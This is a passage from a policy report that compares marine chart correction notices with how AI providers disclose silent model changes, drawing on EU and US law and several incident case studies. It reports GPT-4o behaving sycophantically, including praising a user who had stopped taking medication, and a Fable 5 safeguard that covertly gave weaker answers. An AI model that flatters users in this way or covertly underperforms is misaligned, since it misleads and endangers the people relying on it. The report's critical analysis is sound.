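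The usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a model, have the same defect because all nine providers apply them to the whole service rather than to specific versions. If a provider tightened its rules on medical advice in June, an auditor could not tell from the policy which snapshots had operated under the old rules.

The Scorecard counts only what an outsider can see, so it may miss what a provider tells its business customers privately. A large pharmacy chain with an account manager might receive unpublished warnings that a single shop using the same model would not. Hydrographic offices avoid that inequality by publishing the same notice for everyone. One of the Scorecard's 29 questions is whether developers hear about changes when they occur, which is close to asking whether a hazard notice exists. The paper reports totals for the other four questions about changelogs,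 but not for that one.

### Terms that discourage checking

An operator might run independent tests to make up for poor disclosure, but contracts can restrict them. The Scorecard lists six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking. Cohere's terms forbid using its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products, which they could apply to some benchmarking.

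Those two kinds of clause should perhaps not count equally. A pharmacy that tests its own chatbot on 600 dose questions is not building a rival model, so a provider seems unlikely to object. The clauses are a bigger problem for a university or a rival company that wants to test a provider's warnings. In July 2025, for example, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a competing-product clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns.

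The three providers without such restrictions, Meta, DeepSeek and AI21, each scored 15 or less overall. Cohere ranks near the top but has the most explicit ban, so a company can publish a lot about its models and still reserve the right to stop others from checking what it publishes.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking by auditors, researchers and people working on governance. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider. The condition against commercial aims would exclude most operators, including the pharmacy, even though such operators might discover that a notice is wrong.

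### What a changelog study can count

Changelogs give some idea of what providers choose to announce. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, which draws on a research brief by the Future Society, a non-profit, examined 143 changelogs from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, dated October 2023 to January 2025. It found that 61.1 per cent of the updates could increase systemic risk, meaning harm on a large scale, and that 4.8 per cent focused on improving safety and security.

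The first percentage counts updates with some potential to raise risk, so it does not mean that three updates in five were dangerous. An update could qualify by adding a feature, making the model more capable or bringing it to more people, and the article's examples include the launch of the Gemini app on iPhones. At that rate, a notice for every qualifying update would probably produce far too many notices. The article recommends full risk assessments for updates that expand capabilities, add features or reach new platforms, and lighter treatment for minor improvements.

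The 4.8 per cent figure is based on the purpose of each update, so an update meant to make a model better at mathematics would count as a performance update even if it also changed how the model handles drug doses. Because the researchers worked from changelogs, they could not count changes that providers left out.

Companies can also disclose less about a new generation of models than they did about the last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on what they make public, compared nine companies with their results from 2024. In 2024 Amazon got credit because its Bedrock console labelled each Titan model with a version number. Amazon does not publish how it assigns versions to its newer Nova models. Bedrock does list a lifecycle stage for each model, so a pharmacy can check whether its model is heading for retirement, but not whether it is the same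 model as last month.

The two entries concern different families of models, so Amazon may not have withdrawn anything. But an operator that had built its register around the old version numbers would need another way to maintain it after moving to Nova. A voluntary practice can lapse like this without an announcement.

### Who has to tell whom

The law could require such disclosures. The most extensive rules are in the EU's AI Act of 2024, which imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets credit, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery.

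The Act uses "provider" more widely than this report has so far. The company that trains a general-purpose model is the provider of the *model*. A business that builds a product on the model and puts it into service under its own name is the provider of the *system*, and whoever uses the system professionally is a "deployer". The pharmacy chain would therefore be both provider and deployer of its own chatbot. If a software company built chatbots for clinics, the company would be the provider and the clinics would be deployers.

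The table lists the main duties in the EU, California and New York:

| Rule | Who tells whom | About what | How soon | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | System provider tells deployers | Purpose, accuracy, known risks and planned changes | In the instructions supplied with the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 20 | System provider tells distributors and, where applicable, deployers | A breach of the Act's requirements, and the corrective action | No separate deadline | Same dates |
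| Article 26 | Deployer tells the system provider and authorities | Risks and serious incidents | Without undue delay; immediately for a serious incident | Same dates |
| Article 53 | Model provider informs companies that build on the model | What the model can and cannot do | Documentation must stay up to date | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 72 | Nobody; the system provider collects data | Performance in use | Throughout the system's life | 2 August 2026, with little to apply to yet |
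| Article 73 | System provider tells national authorities | Serious incidents | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026, with little to apply to yet |
| California, SB 53 | Developer tells the state's emergency office | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
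| New York, RAISE Act | Large developer tells the state | Safety incidents | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The late European dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the core rules to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety laws, partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, did not come out until October 2026.

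The amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not the duties to monitor those systems and report incidents (Articles 72 and 73). Until the rules apply, those duties appear to cover almost nothing.

Systems already in use by the new dates will be exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Suppose a private clinic starts using a high-risk system in 2026 and the provider later replaces the underlying model. The provider takes on the full set of duties, including Article 20, only if it decides that the replacement is a significant change. This gives the provider a reason to play down changes that the clinic needs to hear about.

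### The duty that already applies

Article 53 is the only European rule in the table that already requires a model's provider to inform companies that build on the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* quotes the requirement that the provider "draw up, keep up-to-date and make available" documentation to those who intend to integrate the model into their own systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendment left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

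The wording resembles the SOLAS rule that a ship's charts must be "adequate and up to date", but it places the duty on the publisher. Unlike the SOLAS rule, it also allows a provider to make new documentation available without telling anyone that it has changed. The pharmacy, which read the documentation in March, would have to keep checking it for changes. A hydrographic office could meet an equivalent rule by correcting the charts in its shop and issuing no notices.

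The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, fills in some of this. Signatories agree to give downstream businesses the current documentation and to answer requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days. That helps a pharmacy that already suspects a fault with pounds and knows what to ask, but not one that has never thought about it.

The code also carries little legal weight. The European Parliament and Council describe codes of this kind as having "limited legal effect". Following one does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance with the Act that following a harmonised standard would. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

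A contract could do more. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus made breaches of this requirement punishable by a fine. The article does not mention hazard notices, but a software company could use it to demand them, with numbers, snapshots and deadlines. The EU has postponed this requirement. Companies can already agree on such a clause, although a small pharmacy has little power to change a large AI provider's standard terms.

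### Warnings for operators and reports for regulators

Article 20 seems to come closest to a duty to issue hazard notices. According to the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers.

A breach of the Act triggers Article 20, but a system can be hazardous without breaching the Act. Suppose a clinic's dose calculator has a stated accuracy of 95 per cent, and its provider discovers that most of the errors affect children whose weights are in pounds. The overall figure is still correct. The clinic would want to know at once, but the provider could argue that the system conforms to the Act, so Article 20 does not require it to tell anyone.

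A separate paragraph covers systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must investigate at once, together with any deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities. The paragraph does not mention other deployers, so if one clinic reported a fault, another clinic using the same system might not hear about it.

Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions for use that cover foreseeable risks and any changes the provider had planned when the system was first assessed. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that the Act focuses on "substantial modification", a change outside the original plan that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Retraining or a new interface may not meet that definition but can still change how a doctor should interpret the results.

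Abraham and Bucknall similarly complain that governance rules for general-purpose models often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial" without providing a behavioural test to decide it. The Commission's guidelines do include a numerical threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. A provider can edit a hidden instruction with almost no computing power, so such a threshold would miss the edit whatever its effect on customers.

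Deployers also have duties under Article 26. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) summarises them as monitoring the system, informing those concerned if it presents a risk, and suspending its use. The duty to inform corresponds to the mariner's report to the hydrographic office. Employers must also notify workers before using a high-risk system on them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The provision does not require another notice when the system changes.

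The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a report once someone has come to serious harm. Its deadlines are maximums, and the provider must report sooner if it has already established a likely causal link. It can send an incomplete report and finish it later, much as a hydrographic office can issue a preliminary notice. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not investigate in any way that alters the system so that the cause could be hidden. For a hosted model, this would mean preserving the snapshot, filters and instructions that were running at the time.

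These reports go to the national authority in the country where the incident happened, which must act within seven days and notify the Commission immediately. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes one aim as an "early warning system", but the warning is for market surveillance authorities, and Article 73 does not require anyone to alert other operators. SOLAS, by contrast, requires a warning to nearby ships as well as to authorities.

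The fault in notice 17/26 would not lead to a report in any case, because a pharmacist noticed it and nobody was hurt. Hydrographic offices, by contrast, issue a notice about a dangerous rock even if no ship has hit it.

An older law, the EU's Medical Device Regulation, requires something closer to a true notice. A manufacturer that takes corrective action over a medical device already in use must send users a "field safety notice" without delay. The notice must identify the device, explain the risk without understating it, and tell users what to do. Ferrario and Hatherley's stroke system would probably count as a medical device, so the hospitals using it would have this protection. A general-purpose model has no medical purpose of its own, so its provider would not normally have to send such notices, even if hundreds of pharmacies used the model to answer questions about medicines.

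### American state laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, a very large amount of computing power. Before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a report that includes its intended uses and restrictions on its use. The largest companies must also include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Nobody is required to send these reports to operators.

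Reports of critical safety incidents go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests. The law addresses extreme events, such as a developer losing control of a model and someone being hurt or killed as a result. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that doubled children's medicine doses in separate households would be very unlikely to qualify, however many children were affected.

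New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it too requires developers to report serious incidents to the state. An operator would learn of an incident only if the state or the developer chose to share it.

Colorado's 2024 AI act took a different approach. Its original text required developers of high-risk systems to tell the attorney general and "all known deployers" about known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to do so within 90 days of finding that a system had probably caused such discrimination, or of receiving a credible report of it from a deployer. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act to 30 June 2026 to give itself time to reconsider it. The original wording is therefore more useful as an example of how to draft such a rule than as a guide to developers' current obligations to their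 customers in Colorado.

The provision's wording solves a problem that the other laws leave open. A single discovery requires the developer to warn both the regulator and the businesses using the system, and updating a web page is not enough to warn the businesses. A rule for hazard notices could use the same structure and cover dangers to health as well as discrimination.

The 90-day deadline would need to be much shorter. Suppose a pharmacy chain's chatbot received 10,000 dose questions a month with weights in pounds and got 7 per cent of them wrong, as in notice 17/26. A provider that took the full 90 days to send its warning would comply with the rule, but the chatbot would have given about 2,100 wrong answers by then.

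## Models that changed without adequate notice

A deadline like Colorado's starts when the developer finds a problem or a customer reports one. Before that, a product may be behaving differently while its provider doesn't know, doesn't think the change matters, or has decided not to mention it. AI companies have published accounts of several such episodes since 2025, most with exact dates that show how early a hazard notice could have gone out.

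### What can change behind a model's name

When a customer types a question into the pharmacy's chatbot, the software first adds the system prompt. A safety classifier, which is a smaller AI system, checks the text for dangerous requests, and a router sends it to a group of servers. The servers use the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers it learned in training, to calculate a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). They do this arithmetic at a certain numerical precision, pick a token, and repeat until the answer is complete. The provider can change any of these steps without renaming the model.

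| Layer | What a change might do to the chatbot | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Alter its answers on any subject | OpenAI, April 2025; DeepSeek, from 2024 |
| System prompt | Add an instruction, such as to answer briefly | xAI, May 2025; Anthropic, April 2026 |
| Safety classifier | Block some questions or pass them to a weaker model | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Routing | Send questions to servers set up for other work | Anthropic, August 2025 |
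| Numerical precision | Make the servers overlook the likeliest next word | Anthropic, August 2025 |
| Product surface | Change one product while others stay the same | Anthropic, March 2026 |

Abraham and Bucknall sort such changes into model, system and surface layers. They count reduced precision as a change to the model, which makes sense when a host stores the weights with fewer bits. But a host can also change the precision of the arithmetic without changing the stored weights.

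System cards mostly describe a model's weights and some of its safeguards, which can mislead operators. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that in tests the model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that Anthropic largely addressed this by updating the system prompt of its own chatbot. Operators that use the API write their own system prompts, so they would presumably still have the problem.

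The reason for a provider's silence matters as much as the layer. A provider that hasn't noticed a fault can't describe it, though it can pass on early complaints. Another may announce a change but leave out the hazard, because it doesn't know of one or thinks it too small to mention. A third may know about the change and its effect but deliberately keep quiet. Better notices would help most in the second case, whereas deliberate silence is a matter of policy.

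### Five weeks to the first explanation

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three separate faults in the company's servers, none of which involved retraining a model.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer documents. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread work among the servers accidentally sent more requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. Customers whose request went to a wrong server tended to stay on it for the rest of the conversation, so some got many bad answers while others noticed nothing.

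The second fault began on 25 August, when a wrong setting caused the models to occasionally produce words that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault was a mismatch in numerical precision. The model calculated its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the software that prepared the code for the chips converted some steps to 32 bits. Steps that should have produced the same most likely token sometimes produced different ones, and that token could drop out of consideration. Anthropic had added a workaround for one form of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding another fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable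 tokens, which now sometimes returned completely wrong ones. The same question could get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

The company's usual tests missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers.

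Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its status page, reported two of the faults on 9 September, five weeks after the first began. It mentioned an investigation opened the week before. The full explanation followed on 17 September. The entry was better than most status reports because it gave the affected models and dates, but it described the problem only as "degraded output quality", so an operator would not have known to look for stray Thai characters.

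Anthropic could not have issued a notice on 5 August, because it didn't know anything was wrong. By late August, the complaints were frequent enough for it to open an investigation. It could then have issued a preliminary notice that Sonnet 4 was giving some users poor answers for unknown reasons, which might have reached operators before the worst day.

That notice would have needed a label identifying the host. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's cloud. The other two faults didn't affect outside hosts.

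### An edit at 3.15 in the morning

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something unrelated, such as business software. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that an unauthorised edit to the bot's system prompt, made at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time, had bypassed the company's review process and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

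According to xAI, whoever made the edit did so without the company's knowledge. Users noticed within the day because Grok's replies were public and anyone could compare them. Customers using a pharmacy's AI system each see only their own conversation, so a similar edit there could go unnoticed for much longer.

xAI's explanation took up to two days. The statement refers to an incident "yesterday", while The Decoder (2025) dates it 16 May, a difference that time zones may explain. xAI did not say who was responsible or publish the exact wording of the edit. Grok itself blamed a "rogue employee", but a chatbot has no special knowledge of who edits its prompt. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February.

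Nobody could have expected a notice before the edit, but once the strange replies appeared, xAI could have issued a preliminary one listing the products that used the altered prompt. Its later statement mentioned only the bot on X, and operators would have found that information useful on the first day.

xAI promised extra checks on prompt changes, round-the-clock monitoring, and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Publishing them gives outsiders a dated record, but it would expose another unauthorised edit only if the public copy came automatically from the prompt in use. If an employee had to upload each new version, someone who had already evaded the review could simply leave the public copy alone.

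### Too subtle to announce

In April 2025, OpenAI knowingly changed ChatGPT but misjudged the effect. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind the chatbot. OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* repeats a CNN report that when a user said they had stopped taking medication, ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you."

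The problem arose in training. OpenAI improves a model by scoring its answers and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

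Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off". However, the update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test results and user feedback more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

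By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, ChatGPT users went from the old model to the new one, then to the new one with a different prompt, then back to the old one, all under the name GPT-4o. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of ChatGPT users at 500 million a week.

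OpenAI published its detailed account on 2 May, eight days after the rollout began. The company said that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle", and that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce future updates, including subtle ones, and to explain their known limitations.

Keeping that promise on 24 April would have produced only a weak notice. OpenAI could have disclosed the new training score and its testers' unease, but nobody there had yet identified sycophancy as the hazard. On 27 April, the company understood the problem well enough to start correcting it and could have issued a proper hazard notice. The notice would still have been worth sending after OpenAI restored the old version, because someone the chatbot had encouraged to stop taking a medicine that weekend might not have started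 again.

### One name, ten releases

The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under that alias over 19 months. At one point DeepSeek upgraded both deepseek-chat and its programming alias, deepseek-coder, to a single model that combined chat and programming abilities. It kept both names so that customers' software would keep working.

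DeepSeek's release notes recorded these changes, but an operator that didn't read the notes might have gone on relying on its tests of the first model.

DeepSeek's notes are a clearer example of announcing changes without describing their hazards. The company is one of two in Abraham and Bucknall's Scorecard that published no numerical safety results, and it got no credit for comparing the safety of successive versions. An operator could learn that a new model had been released, but not whether it was more likely than the previous one to give a wrong dose.

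DeepSeek chose its release dates, so it could have sent a preliminary notice before every release. Listing the hazards in those notices would have required it to test each new version against the previous one and publish the results.

### Three changes to Claude Code

A well-documented case from 2026 combined an announced change with a fault that nobody had noticed. It involved Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributed weeks of complaints to three changes:

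| Change | Started | Ended | What users experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Faster but less intelligent answers |
| Faulty deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| System prompt instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Worse programming |

Anthropic explained in a message inside the product why it had lowered the model's default effort from high to medium. It had found that the high setting sometimes made the model think for so long that the program seemed to freeze. Its tests had already shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, so it could have disclosed this on the first day, but it is unclear from its account whether the message did. After complaints, Anthropic made the setting more prominent, but most users stayed on medium. A notice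 that relies on users to act may change little if the default stays the same.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it did something. To save costs, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a programming error, the software instead cleared it on every later turn of that session. The error passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

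Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, but it fixed the fault on 10 April, 13 days before it publicly explained what had happened. It could have issued a notice then, advising programmers to recheck work from long sessions since 26 March.

The new prompt instruction limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. It was almost the same as the invented instruction that made the pharmacy's chatbot omit warnings. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. In a wider set of tests run later, performance fell by 3 per cent on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction. The explanation came three days later.

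Goldman (2026) later wrote in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had "quietly" rolled out changes to Claude Code. The word is fair for the deletion fault but less fair for the cut in effort, which Anthropic had explained to users at the time.

All three changes were made outside the model, and customers who used the API directly were unaffected. A notice listing only the affected model snapshots would therefore have alarmed those customers needlessly. The notice would also have needed to give the Claude Code version number, such as 2.1.101, which fixed the deletion fault.

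### What Claude Fable 5's users were told

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model has the same weights as the more restricted Claude Mythos 5, but with extra safety classifiers. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, would answer requests that the classifiers linked to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or *distillation*, the use of one model's answers to train another. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions and said it would tell users every time.

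The notice users received depended on the product. According to the system card, Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus and told the user which model had answered. The API blocked the request by default and gave the operator a reason. If the operator had opted for an automatic switch to another model instead, the response recorded the switch.

An operator that monitored only errors could still miss the refusals. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for programmers, explains that a refusal arrives with the standard web code for success. A pharmacy could have been badly affected, because Anthropic had set the classifiers to catch most requests about biology and chemistry, and questions about medicines might well trigger them. The pharmacy's customers would learn of a switch to Opus only if the pharmacy told them.

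Anthropic had announced this routing for a named model and also reported each instance, so it was not a silent change. A further safeguard targeted people developing advanced AI models, for instance by building the systems used to train them. According to the system card's original wording, which has since been replaced but is preserved in Willison (2026), this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable would give a less effective answer itself instead of switching to another model. Anthropic's methods included altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it worked, and applying a small amount of extra training.

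The launch announcement did not mention this safeguard. Anthropic disclosed it in the introduction to a 319-page system card, where it estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The share would be far higher for somebody building a training system.

By the definition used here, even this was not strictly a silent change, because Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard for a named model on the model's release date, and no earlier Fable 5 had behaved differently. But Anthropic deliberately did not tell researchers when the safeguard affected an answer. A researcher who received a poor answer could not tell, even after reading the system card, whether the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had weakened it.

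In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic gave its reasons for hiding the safeguard. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. The point about probing has some merit, because an evader can learn from a refusal which wording failed. But hiding the safeguard also hid its mistakes from legitimate users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported critics' concern that academics would be unable to benchmark the model. A low score might reflect the safeguard instead of the model's ability.

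The backlash began within hours, after readers found the paragraph in the system card. Goldman reported that by 10 June Anthropic had apologised and agreed to make the safeguard visible. Requests that triggered it would go to Opus 4.8, with a notification each time. On 11 June the company revised the card and noted in a list of changes at the front that an earlier version described different safeguards. Anyone who wants to read the original description needs an old copy of the card.

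Anthropic could have issued a full hazard notice on 9 June, since it had designed the safeguard and knew which uses the safeguard affected. The notice would have warned AI developers in general, but they would also have needed a message with each weakened answer.

Three weeks later, Anthropic handled another change to Fable 5 more openly. It had suspended the model for everyone on 12 June, after the US government imposed export controls, because it could not check users' nationalities in real time. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the model would return the next day with a new cybersecurity classifier. It also disclosed that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine programming. It did not say how many more, so operators knew what to test for but had to measure the effect themselves.

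## Why the analogy fails when the model is silently altered

After Anthropic's post about Fable 5's return, operators at least knew what to test for. When a provider changes a model and announces nothing, an operator has no date to test from and no reason to doubt the tests it ran in March. Marine notices offer less help here, because chart correction rests on four premises:

1. The chart stays as it is until its holder changes it.
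2. Each correction refers to an identified edition.
3. The office that issues the notices reports hazards and does not create them.
4. The navigator can check the water independently of the chart.

In an invented case, the provider of halyard-3-2026-03-02, the snapshot in notice 17/26, edits the model's hidden instructions on 10 July 2026 to make its answers friendlier. The model used to ask for a patient's age before discussing a dose, but after the edit it often doesn't. The provider keeps the snapshot's name and doesn't announce the change.

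The silent change weakens the second premise most. Every notice about this snapshot depends on its name, and since 10 July the name has covered two systems that behave differently. An operator therefore cannot infer from the unchanged name that the behaviour is unchanged. Abraham and Bucknall call this pattern "pinned identifiers without behavioral guarantees". If the provider issues notice 23/26 in August and lists 17/26 as the previous one, the pharmacy will find no notice missing, because the provider issued none about the July change.

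The third premise also fails, although it was never wholly true at sea. The Coast Guard, for example, both moves buoys and issues the notices that report the moves. Mariners can accept this because anyone who sails past can see the buoy, whereas nobody outside the provider can see a hidden instruction.

The fourth premise partly holds. The pharmacy can question the model at any time, much as a ship can measure the depth beneath it. But an echo sounder can run throughout a voyage, and even a single reading is informative. The pharmacy must ask hundreds of questions to estimate an error rate, and the result applies only to the system that answered that day. Some providers offer settings that reduce random variation between answers, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that these settings do not guarantee that the same snapshot stays in use.

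Whether the first premise holds depends on what counts as the chart.

### Two ways to read the analogy

So far, this report has compared the model to the water and the system card to the chart. The first premise then holds, because the pharmacy's copy of the card hasn't changed. A silent change to the model is like a new shoal that the chart doesn't show, and the first ship to notice it can report it. Hydrographic offices deal with such shoals every week. If this comparison is right, AI would need only a good reporting form and someone to assess the reports.

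A shoal builds up without anyone deciding that it should, but somebody at the provider wrote the new instruction on 10 July, and the company's own systems probably recorded the time. Waiting for customers to discover the change makes little sense when the provider could write it down in five minutes. The comparison with a shoal is fair only for changes that the provider itself hasn't noticed, such as the routing error that sent some of Anthropic's customers to the wrong servers in August 2025.

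The alternative is to treat the model as the chart. The pharmacy's chatbot relies on the model's answers as a ship relies on its chart, and the water corresponds to the facts those answers describe, such as how much paracetamol a 20-kilogram child can safely take. A silent change to the model is then like someone secretly redrawing the chart while keeping its number, edition and last listed correction the same. The record card still lists the chart as current, so the quartermaster can complete every routine check without finding anything wrong.

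This reading explains the danger better. A navigator knows that any chart may omit a shoal and allows for it, but a redrawn chart comes with a record that someone has checked it. The pharmacy's register is misleading in the same way after 10 July. The snapshot, prompts and tools all match the entry that the chief pharmacist signed, so the register shows her approval of a system that she never tested.

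It also suggests an independent check. A printed reference book on medicines doesn't change when the provider edits its model, so a pharmacist can compare the chatbot's doses with the book. But the comparison works only for answers that can be true or false. If the model starts refusing questions about overdoses, the refusal makes no factual claim to check. It is more like a closed channel, which fits the first reading better.

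### A moved buoy, and a trial on some of the users

Suppose the Coast Guard moves a buoy 200 metres to follow a shifting channel, but by mistake the notice never goes out. The next navigator to take a bearing on the buoy sees that it is not where the chart shows it, and reports this.

A provider might similarly change the point at which its model stops answering and refers the customer to a pharmacist. If the system card stated the old limit precisely, any operator could find the discrepancy by testing and report it, and the provider could correct the card. Reporting works here if the model is treated as the water, though more slowly than an announcement would have.

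If the model is the chart, silently altering it is like moving a printed mark while the buoy stays in place. A navigator who notices the mismatch will probably suspect the buoy first, because buoys drag their anchors and printed charts don't change on their own. The pharmacy's programmers would be inclined to make the same mistake, searching their own code for days before suspecting a model whose name hadn't changed.

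The two readings give different answers when a provider tests a new version on some of its users. Suppose it moves 5 per cent of accounts to the new version for two weeks without changing the model's name. The old version never confuses pounds with kilograms, but the new one does so in 7 per cent of answers. If 100 pharmacies each ask the model 400 questions during those two weeks, on average five will find about 28 errors each and the other 95 will find none.

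Water cannot behave like this. Two ships in the same spot at the same moment don't measure depths of 6 and 12 metres. An assessor who thought of the model as water would ask other pharmacies to confirm the five reports, which is the usual safeguard against unreliable witnesses. Nearly all of them would get clean results, and the assessor would reasonably set the five reports aside even though they were reliable.

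If the provider instead chose the version afresh for each question, every pharmacy would have an expected error rate of 0.35 per cent, or an average of 1.4 errors in 400 questions. About a quarter of the pharmacies would see no errors. No one could sort the answers by version afterwards. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider whose programming interface discloses how it routed a request.

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "synchronic variation" for differences between copies of one system in use at the same time, as opposed to change over time. In his example, a doctor enters the same symptoms at two hospitals and gets two different diagnoses, because each hospital has updated its copy using its own patients' data. The doctor at least knows which hospital she is in, whereas a pharmacy in the trial doesn't know which version it has.

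Unlike water, charts can vary in this way, as NOAA's print-on-demand charts once did. The printer included every correction published up to the day of purchase, so a copy bought in June could differ from one of the same edition bought in March. Each copy also showed, as NOAA explained, the dates of the latest notices applied to it, so a navigator with both copies could see how they differed and which to use.

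A provider could run its trial on the same condition. It may not want customers to know which version is new, since that could affect their judgment, but it could still announce the trial and mark each answer "A" or "B". The assessor would then see at once that all the bad answers came from B.

### Electronic charts change by themselves too

Most of the argument so far has assumed a paper chart that only the navigator can alter. A serious objection is that large ships now mostly use electronic charts, which change when a file arrives from ashore, without anyone aboard redrawing them. If navigators accept that, operators could presumably accept models that change remotely.

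The objection is right about the first premise. IMO's *Performance Standards for Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)* (2022) call for the ship's system to apply official updates automatically, without disturbing the display in use. The chart therefore changes without its holder changing it, and ships can still navigate.

But the second premise is stricter for electronic charts than it ever was for paper. Under IHO's *S-57 Appendix B Product Specifications* (2000), offices divide the sea into rectangular cells, each with its own file. The name NL600021.000, for instance, contains a code for the producing office, a 6 for a berthing chart, and the cell's own code. The ending .000 marks a complete chart. Updates to it end in .001, .002 and so on up to .999, and offices must use these numbers "sequentially, without omission". The specification gives an example, part of which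 runs as follows:

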